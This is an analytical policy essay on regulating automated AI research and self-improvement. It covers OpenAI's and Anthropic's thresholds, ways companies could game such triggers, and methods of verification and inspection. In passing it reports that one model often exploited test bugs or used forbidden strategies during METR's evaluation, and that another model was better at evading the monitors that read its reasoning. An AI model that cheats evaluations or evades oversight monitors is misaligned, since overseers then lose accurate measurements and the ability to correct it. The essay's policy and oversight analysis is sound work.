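The training test scores an AI agent by the fraction of the original training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, improved substantially on its predecessor in this test. OpenAI cautions that the test uses a small training setup and doesn't show that a model could design and run training at the frontier.

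None of these tests directly measures the quantity in the threshold. A model might be excellent at finding bugs and still save researchers little time if they spend most of the week waiting for chips. OpenAI therefore has to judge whether a set of scores shows that the model is as useful as a mid-career engineer for every researcher. It had also just changed the tests, which makes comparisons with earlier releases harder. It did so because models were close to full marks on one older test and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

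METR also examined GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to measure its time horizon, but the model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies unusually often, and METR did not consider the result robust. Based on other evaluations and on incidents that OpenAI had shared, METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This is good evidence that the model was below Critical, but much weaker evidence that it was below High, which a model can reach while people still run the research.

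OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it has deployed externally, which implies that it had not given GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the same rating. The description leaves open whether an internal model reached High earlier, which matters because an internal model could speed up OpenAI's research just as well as a public one.

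The split between Astra and Sol suggests that a trigger for AI research can separate models that other capability triggers do not. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

OpenAI released Astra to customers despite its High rating, as its framework allowed. The company strengthened its monitoring and its checks on the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the rating but doubts that these measures would be enough when they mattered most. One reason for concern is that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Those monitors become more important as a model does more of the company's research.

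### Anthropic's ratings

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The company added that this was becoming harder to rule out, and that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had already found a way to rely less on the rating. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had rated the model below the threshold. A regulator could use the same trigger, because it is often easier to show that a new model is stronger than an old one than that it could replace an employee.

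Two weeks after that decision, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold when it completely rewrote the policy. The timing looks convenient, since the company would soon have been unable to rule out crossing the threshold. But crossing it would have changed less than it seems, because Anthropic had promised sabotage reports. The rewrite also changed many other parts of the policy.

Anthropic may now be close to the replacement threshold as well. METR's October estimate of the company's acceleration was at the cutoff of two, with plausible values on both sides. Anthropic's policy calls for a baseline without significant AI help, but METR's comparison period ended in October 2025, by which time AI may already have been contributing to the research.

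### The case against OpenAI's Critical threshold

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026) argues that the Critical threshold triggers too late, that OpenAI certifies its own compliance, and that nobody can measure the quantities involved.

The timing argument concerns the lagging indicator, which requires progress to be five times as fast for "several months". If that means six months, then by the time the trigger fires the company has made as much progress as 30 months (5 × 6) at the old pace would have brought. The critique rounds this up to about three years. It also generously assumes that the pace jumps from normal to fivefold and stays there. If the pace instead rose steadily to fivefold over the preceding six months, that period would add 18 months of progress, for a total of four years. At OpenAI's example pace of four weeks per generation, the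 company could build six generations of models during the six months of waiting.

Anthropic uses a twofold cutoff, which would allow only 12 months of progress in the same six months. Its wording also sets no fixed waiting period, since an expected doubling can be enough to meet the threshold.

OpenAI's leading indicator should give an earlier warning, but the critique dismisses it because a "superhuman research-scientist agent" would already be better at AI research than the best people. That is a fair objection to waiting for proof of that ability, but a company would act sooner if it treated a model as Critical as soon as it couldn't rule the ability out, as OpenAI did with Astra's cybersecurity skills in August.

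The complaint about self-certification is weaker than it was. The critique found that the system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 for self-improvement two months later. OpenAI still chose what to share and made the final decision, whereas the critique argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

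The critique objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement", gives no way to tell when two releases represent equal progress, and doesn't specify how long "several months" is. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly pre-training algorithms become more efficient, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The critique suggests that this kind of uncertainty might hide even a fivefold acceleration.

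The upper end of Epoch's interval is about 3.2 times the lower end, so a fivefold change should be detectable, but a twofold change might not be. METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration likewise rules out a fivefold pace but leaves open whether the pace has doubled.

Lowering the cutoff therefore addresses the complaint about timing but worsens the one about measurement. A lower cutoff takes effect earlier, but it is much harder to tell when a company has crossed it, so it suits a duty to report better than a requirement to halt.

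The critique also cites a clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep stronger safeguards than the competitor, and judge for itself that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

### A two-month time horizon as a replacement

The critique proposes the simpler rule of halting when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. Two months is about how long a good researcher without AI needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The critique acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but developers would know it beforehand and an independent body would measure the horizon. In May, when the horizon was doubling about every three and a half months, the critique expressed hope that the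 rule would leave roughly two years to prepare.

This is much more concrete than OpenAI's wording, but it still needs a definition of "month". A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, and a calendar month is about 730. Going from 170 to 730 hours takes slightly more than two doublings, so the choice of definition moves the date of the halt by over seven months. METR measures human working time, which suggests using the 170-hour month and therefore the earlier date.

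A bigger problem emerged in July, when METR could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. A law that required a halt at a two-month horizon would need a rule for such cases, because the measured horizon is higher if cheating counts as success than if it counts as failure. If it counts as failure, developers might get a lower official score, and so fewer duties, because their models cheat.

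The proposed trigger could also fire on models that cannot do a researcher's job, because a model could pass the two-month mark on checkable software tasks and still do much worse on research tasks that need judgement. This is a weakness in a trigger for a halt, but the same score would be a sensible reason to start an outside review.

### Why developers keep the wording flexible

Anthropic's policy used to be more specific. The original version included a sixfold buffer, so that testers would have warning well before a model reached a dangerous capability, and set aside 1% of compute for drawing out what a model could do. Anthropic removed both in October 2024 because new research kept making such details obsolete and the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer. It also stopped naming tests in advance, on the grounds that fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than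 the danger warrants.

Anthropic found that listing the exact safeguards for future models was too rigid, so its current policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For automated research, a developer should make a strong case that even users backed by leading states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, that its own staff can't misuse the models to cause one, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Because AI might by then produce much of the evidence, the developer should also consider whether the models have manipulated it.

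These are good reasons for a company that can revise its policy four times in under five months. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree greatly about what counts as a good argument. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, may be sensible.

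Anthropic's regular risk reports must already cover any internal model that the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research, if the deployment began by the report's cutoff date. This is close to an activity trigger, because it depends on how the company uses the model and doesn't require anyone to calculate the pace of progress. "Large-scale" and "fully autonomous" still need definitions, but an inspector could use records of what the company's agents are running to check whether a deployment meets them.

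### From fixed commitments to recommendations

The February 2026 rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses Anthropic's threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3 drops that promise and turns the safeguards Anthropic considers necessary for the whole industry into recommendations. The company's own unconditional commitments are more modest.

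The old policy had two thresholds for automated research. If a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to produce a detailed case of how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A higher threshold covered dramatic acceleration of research. Version 3 kept only the higher threshold, and replaced the required case with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument". A security standard that would protect a model's weights from theft by governments also became a recommendation. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in use.

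Anthropic still has plans for a model that crosses the threshold, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and regular checks on its models' behaviour. It promises to delay development in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
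- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor. That may be the most likely situation, since the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored roughly the same on Epoch's index in November. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases but has not committed to pausing.

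The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund find this largely convincing. They also note that the old promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection.

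Their first reaction to the rewrite was negative, but they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would probably not keep. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments but not the new risk reports, and that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work. An outside review is mandatory only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

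A law could solve the collective action problem by binding every major developer in its jurisdiction, though it would not bind foreign competitors. Williams and Freund describe another problem that a law would not remove. Under its old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause. A statutory halt would give every developer the same reason, and developers would still hold most of the evidence.

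## How a self-improvement trigger could be gamed, and what could be verified

A company can often avoid a self-improvement trigger by changing how it organises or describes its research, without making the research slower or safer. Some of these changes would be ordinary business decisions that happen to take the company outside the rule. Which changes work depends on whether the rule concerns activity, access, ability or the use of computing power.

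### Nominal approval

A developer can easily avoid an activity trigger that covers only autonomous or unsupervised work by having a person approve everything. Suppose an engineer approves 240 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day. The records would show 240 human decisions, even though the engineer had an average of only two minutes for each.

Companies have a reason to keep approval quick, whatever the law requires. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without those waits, the sessions could run up to five times as fast. It also cites a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent favoured 86% of the time. The paper doesn't give the share who would have chosen that option unaided, so it is hard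 to tell how much the agents influenced them.

A regulator could test how well reviewers catch flaws, as well as count their approvals. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and recording how many the reviewers reject. American airport security does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If a company's reviewers caught 19 of 20 planted flaws, their approval would be evidence that they were supervising the work. If they caught only two, the law could treat the work as unsupervised. Reviewers may take more care when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how careful they usually are. No leading AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

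### Rearranging access, models and companies

If a rule is triggered when a model has access to weights, a company can avoid it by withholding that access and having an engineer start the training run. The model still writes the training code and the launch command, and the engineer only runs the command. The company can then truthfully show an inspector that the model has no permission to change any weights. To prevent this, the rule has to cover models that write training code as well as models that run it.

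A company can avoid a trigger based on what a single model can do by dividing the work among several models. One model might propose experiments, another write the code and a third analyse the results, even though none could do all three. Anthropic's substitution condition is harder to avoid this way because it covers what the company's models can do together.

A trigger based on the AI share of a company's research has a different weakness. The share is an average, so it can hide a fully automated project. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On its own, that figure could mean Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a quarter of the projects. Anthropic adds that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured. Pistillo and colleagues propose that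 companies report each type of task separately and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

An owner can also avoid the trigger by reorganizing its affiliates. Suppose AI leads 80% of the work at one laboratory and 10% at a sister laboratory of the same size. Their combined average is 45%, below a 50% threshold. If the threshold applies to each company separately, the owner has a reason to merge them. If the law exempts small companies, the owner has a reason to move the automated work into a small one. A law could prevent both by counting affiliates together when deciding who is covered, and then applying the threshold to each line of research.

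### Relabelling the compute

California's proposed cap on the share of compute used for self-improvement would give companies a reason to call that work something else. Suppose a company with a million chips faces a 10% cap and uses 130,000 of them for AI-run research. It could comply by reclassifying the work on 30,000 chips as product development or safety work. The new label might be defensible, since an experiment that makes a coding agent more reliable can improve a product, reduce a risk and speed up the company's own research.

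An inspector is more likely to catch a company relabelling research as customer service than as safety work, because customers leave records. If a company attributes 600,000 chips to serving customers but its sales account for only 500,000, the inspector can ask what the other 100,000 are used for. Safety research has no customers, so the inspector has no outside figure to compare it with. Requiring a minimum amount of safety work would make the safety label even more attractive. METR planned to verify how much computing Anthropic devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped partway through the assessment.

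### Weak testing

A developer could avoid setting off an ability trigger through weak elicitation. It could give its model only basic tools, a short time limit and one attempt at each research task, then accurately report a low score.

The wording of the AI Incident Reporting Act, one of the federal bills, could create a similar problem. According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), developers would have to report an internal model if it had demonstrated, "when unprompted", that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. A company that never ran a demanding test might have no demonstration to report. A company could also argue that a researcher's instructions had prompted the model, and that reading would exclude most ordinary use of research agents. The bill's sponsors may have meant something narrower by "unprompted",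 but they would need to define the term.

An independent tester and a minimum standard for tools, time and attempts would help. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A low score would therefore remain weak evidence of low capability, even from an honest tester.

### Moving the work abroad

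Moving research to another jurisdiction can defeat any kind of trigger, because the law may not apply there. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that New York's law has limited geographic scope and that it can be unclear how to treat internal systems that run elsewhere.

Regulators usually have some power over foreign companies because those companies want to sell in the regulators' countries. A model used only for internal research is not for sale, so it is easier to move out of regulators' reach than a product. A country could regain some power by requiring a record of how a model was developed before it can be sold there. This requirement would cover a successor to the internal model if it was sold there, but not if it stayed inside the company.

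### The incentive not to measure

A company that would have to halt if its research became highly automated has a reason to stop measuring automation. Suppose a good measurement is worth $5 million to the company as a management tool and has a 20% chance of showing that the company has crossed the threshold. If a halt costs $1 billion, the measurement has an expected cost of $200 million, so the company is better off not measuring. If crossing the threshold only requires a report that costs $1 million, the expected cost is $200,000, so the measurement is well worth making.

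A trigger that halts development could weaken the information companies need to judge whether human review is keeping up with AI-generated work, making them worse at managing the danger it addresses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also warns that companies could understate their automation "for fear of government intervention". Much of the public evidence could disappear, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish their figures voluntarily and could stop.

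A law could require the measurement and treat missing figures as if the company had crossed the threshold. A company would then gain nothing by leaving the figures out, but it could still choose the easiest method that gave a low number. Anthropic's staff survey shows how little such a method might reveal, although there is no sign that the company chose it to get a low number. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion of very low risk on the evidence in the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

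Regulators therefore need to help choose the method, but they may depend on the companies' expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed governance framework because a federal body would develop the framework's missing measurements with the firms being measured. The institute also noted that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

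### Starting with disclosure

The simplest way to weaken companies' incentive not to measure self-improvement is to attach few consequences to reporting a high figure. This is the main argument for starting with disclosure duties and deciding on limits later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's SB 53 as a similar approach, in which companies are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The evidence can then inform later rules. The report lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California still has to address.

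SB 53 already covers some internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every quarter, they must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks. Catastrophic risks include foreseeable and material risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

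These duties leave much of the research unreported. Kwon and Casper note that the law doesn't define how much internal use is "extensive", or which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrote its own scaffolding, took about two weeks, so a company could complete six such runs in a quarter. The state also receives summaries, not the underlying test data. Fist and colleagues add that neither California's law nor New York's requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in at Hugging Face.

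California's whistleblower protections may partly make up for this. They could apply when an employee reasonably believes that automated research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. They might therefore protect an employee who knew that a company had falsely labeled research as "safety" in a legally required report, though the law covers only certain employees. Protection would be much less clear if the false label broke no law and the danger fell short of catastrophic.

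Critics say the "verify" half of the approach is weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly finds that the law gets companies to disclose what they intend to do, while safety requires verified compliance. These criticisms are a good reason to add inspections to disclosure, but a weaker reason to go straight to a halt, because a halt would need the same inspections and give companies more to hide.

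Supporters of disclosure disagree about how much to require. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish their automation figures voluntarily, and would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standard for the figures, with independent checks. The second approach suits a future trigger better, because a regulator can't choose a sensible threshold from numbers that each company calculates differently or can stop publishing.

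### What an outsider could check

| Evidence | What works today | What is still research |
|---|---|---|
| Compute logs and allocation | Checking total chip-hours against bills | Sorting work by purpose, especially if a company disguises it |
| Code changes and approvals | Inspecting the records a company keeps | Proving that the records are complete; automated review that outsiders can trust |
| Staff interviews | Interviews, signed statements and whistleblower channels | Reliable lie detection |
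| Evaluators inside laboratories | Placements that the company agrees to | Little; the main obstacle is legal access |
| Hardware-based verification | Coarse monitoring of power use | Tamper-resistant meters on chips; proof that no undeclared work ran |

Companies already track their compute closely to control costs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says the main difficulty is classifying what that compute is used for, and suggests using software to tag jobs on a computing cluster and the logs of internal agents. An inspector would still need to check a sample by hand, because the company would supply both the data and the categories.

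Scher suggests protecting trade secrets by having an AI reviewer read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations to inspectors. Companies already use AI to find bugs, but inspectors would also need proof that all the relevant code had been reviewed. A cryptographically signed record could reveal later tampering, but not work that nobody had entered. Scher was writing about an international ban on some AI research, which would be much stricter than most triggers, but many of the paper's 28 mechanisms would also work under a national law.

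Some of the review has to be automated because there is too much material for people to read. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That figure covers only dedicated safety reviews, and engineers see other agent output in their daily work. An outside inspector with a small staff would also have too much to read, and would not have that daily contact.

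Interviews can show what an approval meant in practice. An inspector could ask engineers when they last rejected an agent's proposal and why, then compare their answers with the records. Scher notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Another proposal would have at least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements of compliance, which would cost little but be unlikely to stop a determined violator. Financial rewards for whistleblowers could bring more people forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

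Resident inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but evaluators inside AI companies have no comparable legal standing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which companies could redact their non-public information. Before approving its release, they could also withdraw without any announcement. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that governments could require companies to accept embedded auditors, or to let outsiders test a system before the company uses it internally. A government would also need staff for this work. Fist and colleagues recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal AI testing centre, based on an earlier proposal for a staff of 184.

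Hardware could eventually make inspectors less dependent on company records. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak protection against cheating because Nvidia designed them for debugging. A tamper-resistant meter might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

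### Total compute and its purpose

Large amounts of compute leave physical traces. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. It also cites work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78%) to their owners. Detection gets harder as facilities shrink and start to resemble ordinary buildings.

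Research can use too few chips for a satellite to detect reliably. Scher cites a finding by Barnett that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, less than a thousandth of what a satellite can reliably detect. A secret project would still need many more chips to test its ideas at scale, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones.

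An inspector at a known company can find the chips but still has to establish what they are being used for. Training and inference often use power in different patterns, though Fist and colleagues caution that an operator might disguise one as the other. Even telling them apart perfectly would not identify self-improvement, because an agent that answers a customer's question and an agent that designs the next model are both running inference, possibly on the same chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) works towards proof that a cluster ran no undeclared workloads, but sets aside whether the declared workloads follow the rules.

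Automated research does give inspectors one advantage, because AI agents write down much more of what they do than people do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that agents' logs and intermediate outputs can make their work easier to audit than a human researcher's. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people closely. An inspector could pick a random sample of agents and read their instructions to see what the work was for. If researchers can also prove that a cluster ran nothing undeclared, companies will find it much harder to keep incriminating work out of the sample.

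Until then, inspectors can check a company's declared uses of compute against the total on its bills. Scher also suggests watching for unexplained gains in ability. If a company reported almost no AI-led research while its models improved at twice their old rate, that would justify a closer look, though it would not prove a violation.

How much proof a regulator needs depends on whom it is regulating. Fist and colleagues think domestic enforcement may be possible without new technology, because companies fear legal action. That is plausible for a few large companies, where many employees could contradict a false report. Rival governments have less reason to trust each other's records or courts, so an international agreement might have to wait for better hardware or rely on much more intrusive inspections.

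## The three triggers applied to the same developers, singly and together

A regulator with the power to inspect AI companies still has to decide which ones to inspect. The comparison below is hypothetical, and applies the compute, capability and self-modification triggers to four developers:

| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Score on weapons test | Research changes AI makes without meaningful review | Yearly spending on AI research |
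|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated lab | 4 × 10^26 | 70% | 60% | $6 billion |
| Manual lab | 2 × 10^26 | 55% | 5% | $2 billion |
| Distiller | 2 × 10^24 | 60% | 10% | $30 million |
| University group | 10^20 | 8% | 95% | $1 million |

The two labs are large companies. The distiller is a small company that trained its model on a much stronger model's output. The university group studies agents that rewrite their own scaffolding.

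The compute trigger fires above 10^26 operations, as in the American state laws. The capability trigger fires at a score of 50% on a quick test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The self-modification trigger fires when AI makes more than half of the changes to a developer's AI systems without meaningful human review. The rule could base its definition of "meaningful" on the test in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a federal blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). That test covers, among other things, whether reviewers have the time and information to check each change and whether they can step in before other work depends on it.

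Suppose the rule is meant to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. Suppose also that, in a long laboratory trial, only the automated lab's model and the distiller's model would help a novice do the work. The manual lab's model answers questions well but wouldn't get a novice through it. The regulator knows none of this at the start.

### Which triggers fire, and when

Both labs start training in January, finish in June, test their models in July and release them in October. The distiller trains its model in August and publishes the weights the same month. The university group runs a two-week experiment in February.

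| Developer | Compute | Capability | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated lab | January | July | March, when the share passes half |
| Manual lab | January (false alarm) | July (false alarm) | Does not fire |
| Distiller | Does not fire (miss) | September, when an outsider tests the model | Does not fire (miss) |
| University group | Does not fire | Does not fire | February (false alarm) |

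The capability trigger produces the fewest errors, but it is slow. By September anyone may have downloaded the distiller's model, so the correct result comes too late to prevent copies. The compute trigger gives six months' more notice than the capability test for the automated lab, but none for the distiller.

Self-modification does badly here partly because the rule is about weapons. If the rule were meant to keep people in control of AI research, it should cover only the automated lab. The self-modification trigger would then wrongly cover only the university group, while the capability trigger would wrongly cover both the manual lab and the distiller. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start with a threshold that matches the rule's aim. For example, they suggest test results for a rule against misuse, and head count or revenue for an exemption that protects start-ups.

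### Any of, all of, or one after another

A rule can require any one trigger to fire, require all of them, or use a cheap trigger to decide who takes a more expensive test. For the weapons rule, these choices produce the following results:

| Rule | Developers caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | All four | None | Manual lab, university group |
| At least two | Automated lab, manual lab | Distiller | Manual lab |
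| All three | Automated lab | Distiller | None |
| Compute, then the quick test, then the laboratory trial | Automated lab | Distiller | None |
| Compute, self-modification or declared distillation, then the quick test, then the trial | Automated lab, distiller | None | None |

Requiring two triggers produces both kinds of error here. The manual lab sets off the compute and capability triggers together, because a large training run tends to produce a model that answers test questions well. Since these two triggers usually fire together, requiring both is little different from requiring one.

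Suppose a compute trigger catches 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, a capability test catches 90% and 20%, and their errors are unrelated. A rule that applies when either trigger fires catches 98% of the dangerous models and 44% of the harmless ones, while a rule that requires both catches 72% and 6%. If the compute trigger instead misses every dangerous model that the test misses, the either-trigger rule catches only 90% of the dangerous models, the same as the test alone.

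An "any of" rule covers the automated lab in January, when it meets the first trigger, while an "all of" rule does not cover it until July, when the model is finished and may already be in use inside the company. A developer can also escape an "all of" rule by staying below whichever threshold is easiest to avoid, but to escape an "any of" rule it has to stay below all of them.

If a developer must meet every stage's test before the main duty applies, a sequence covers the same developers as an "all of" rule with the same tests. It costs less because most developers never reach the expensive stages. If an outside test cost $2 million, testing 200 models would cost $400 million, nearly five times the minimum yearly budget that Fist and colleagues recommend for the federal AI testing centre. A filter that let through 30 models would reduce the cost to $60 million.

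The later tests can't catch developers that the filter misses, so the filter should be broad. The last row of the table broadens it by also requiring developers to declare any training on a stronger model's output. All four developers then take the quick test, which clears the university group, and the trial clears the manual lab. This assumes that the distiller tells the truth and that the trial gives a clear result, which Anthropic's own laboratory trial did not.

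A rule about control of research could be much simpler. If it required both the compute and self-modification triggers, it would apply only to the automated lab, in March. It would exclude the university group, which uses too little compute, and the manual lab, which would not meet the self-modification condition.

### Compute first, then evaluations

CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares frontier AI rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and finds that they govern in largely similar ways but differ on what they cover. Many proposals start with compute because it can be estimated easily and early. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) uses compute to select the models that then face capability evaluations, reporting duties and incident monitoring. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also describes thresholds as an "initial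 filter".

Which developers the filter catches depends on its level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three levels relative to the frontier of early 2025. A threshold above the frontier, at 10^26, would apply only to models with new abilities that are hard to predict. One at the frontier, at 10^25, might apply only after some dangerous abilities had appeared. One below it, at 10^24, would be the most cautious but could burden developers needlessly. In the worked example, only the lowest threshold catches the distiller, but it would also catch every other model of that size, most of which might be harmless.

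Two proposals from 2026 narrow coverage by adding financial thresholds to compute thresholds. ARI would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover a developer of models above 10^25 operations that also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered developers would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and an independent evaluator would have to give a second opinion.

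Both proposals would cover the two labs, assuming each spends enough on training, but would exclude the distiller on both compute and money. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 wouldn't change this, because the money test, which is meant to spare small firms, would still exclude it. Both proposals say that a definition based on capabilities may eventually be necessary.

The main weakness of the filter-and-test design is that much of the second stage doesn't exist yet. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology finds that OpenAI's proposal for federal law covers the overriding of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors on which the rest depends. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature system of independent evaluators, and ARI would have government examiners do all the work at first.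 Without competent testers, a regulator could use the filter to identify large models but would have little idea which of them are dangerous.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies, which would avoid many measurement problems. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative, and a legislature could instead count spending on compute alone, or combine the two measures.

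This trigger covers the same two labs as the compute trigger, but the two triggers can give different results once AI does more of the research. Suppose the automated lab's agents find a design that needs a tenth of the compute. The lab's next model takes 4 × 10^25 operations, so duties that apply only to models above 10^26 don't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether such a model should still count because a covered model discovered its design, and what to do if people contributed much of the idea. Regulators don't have to settle these questions if the law covers the company, as long as the company keeps spending.

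It also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and scaffold existing models, and requiring a filing for every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals, and report between those dates any decision likely to produce a large gain in ability or a serious risk. This suits self-modification because the duty would be the same whether the gain came from new weights or from scaffolding that an agent had rewritten.

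Some dangers arise from how a company operates as a whole. A developer might guard an important research secret badly, or use a misaligned model both to build new models and to watch for security breaches. Testing a single model would not reveal the first problem and might not reveal the second.

A company could try to split its spending among affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms. I find this convincing for the two labs, whose spending is far above the threshold.

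The distiller is a much harder case. If small companies can build models that help people make weapons, a spending trigger will miss them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in society's defences, and think the largest developers would still need their own rules. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They also warn that ordinary measures of company size can cover large firms that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on general-purpose AI research avoids covering those firms, but still misses small companies with influential models.

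A spending trigger also avoids Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to capability triggers, which is that they give companies a reason not to measure what their models can do. A company that spends enough is covered by the law whatever its tests find, so it can investigate without making its legal position worse.

### The Institute for Progress's if-then plan

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a plan in August 2026 for what the government should do if automated research becomes dangerous. Fist and colleagues propose two steps:

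1. Specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them after careful analysis.
2. If an activity crosses its threshold, give companies incentives to move people and computing power to something else. They could serve more customers, develop applications, make models safer or strengthen society's defences.

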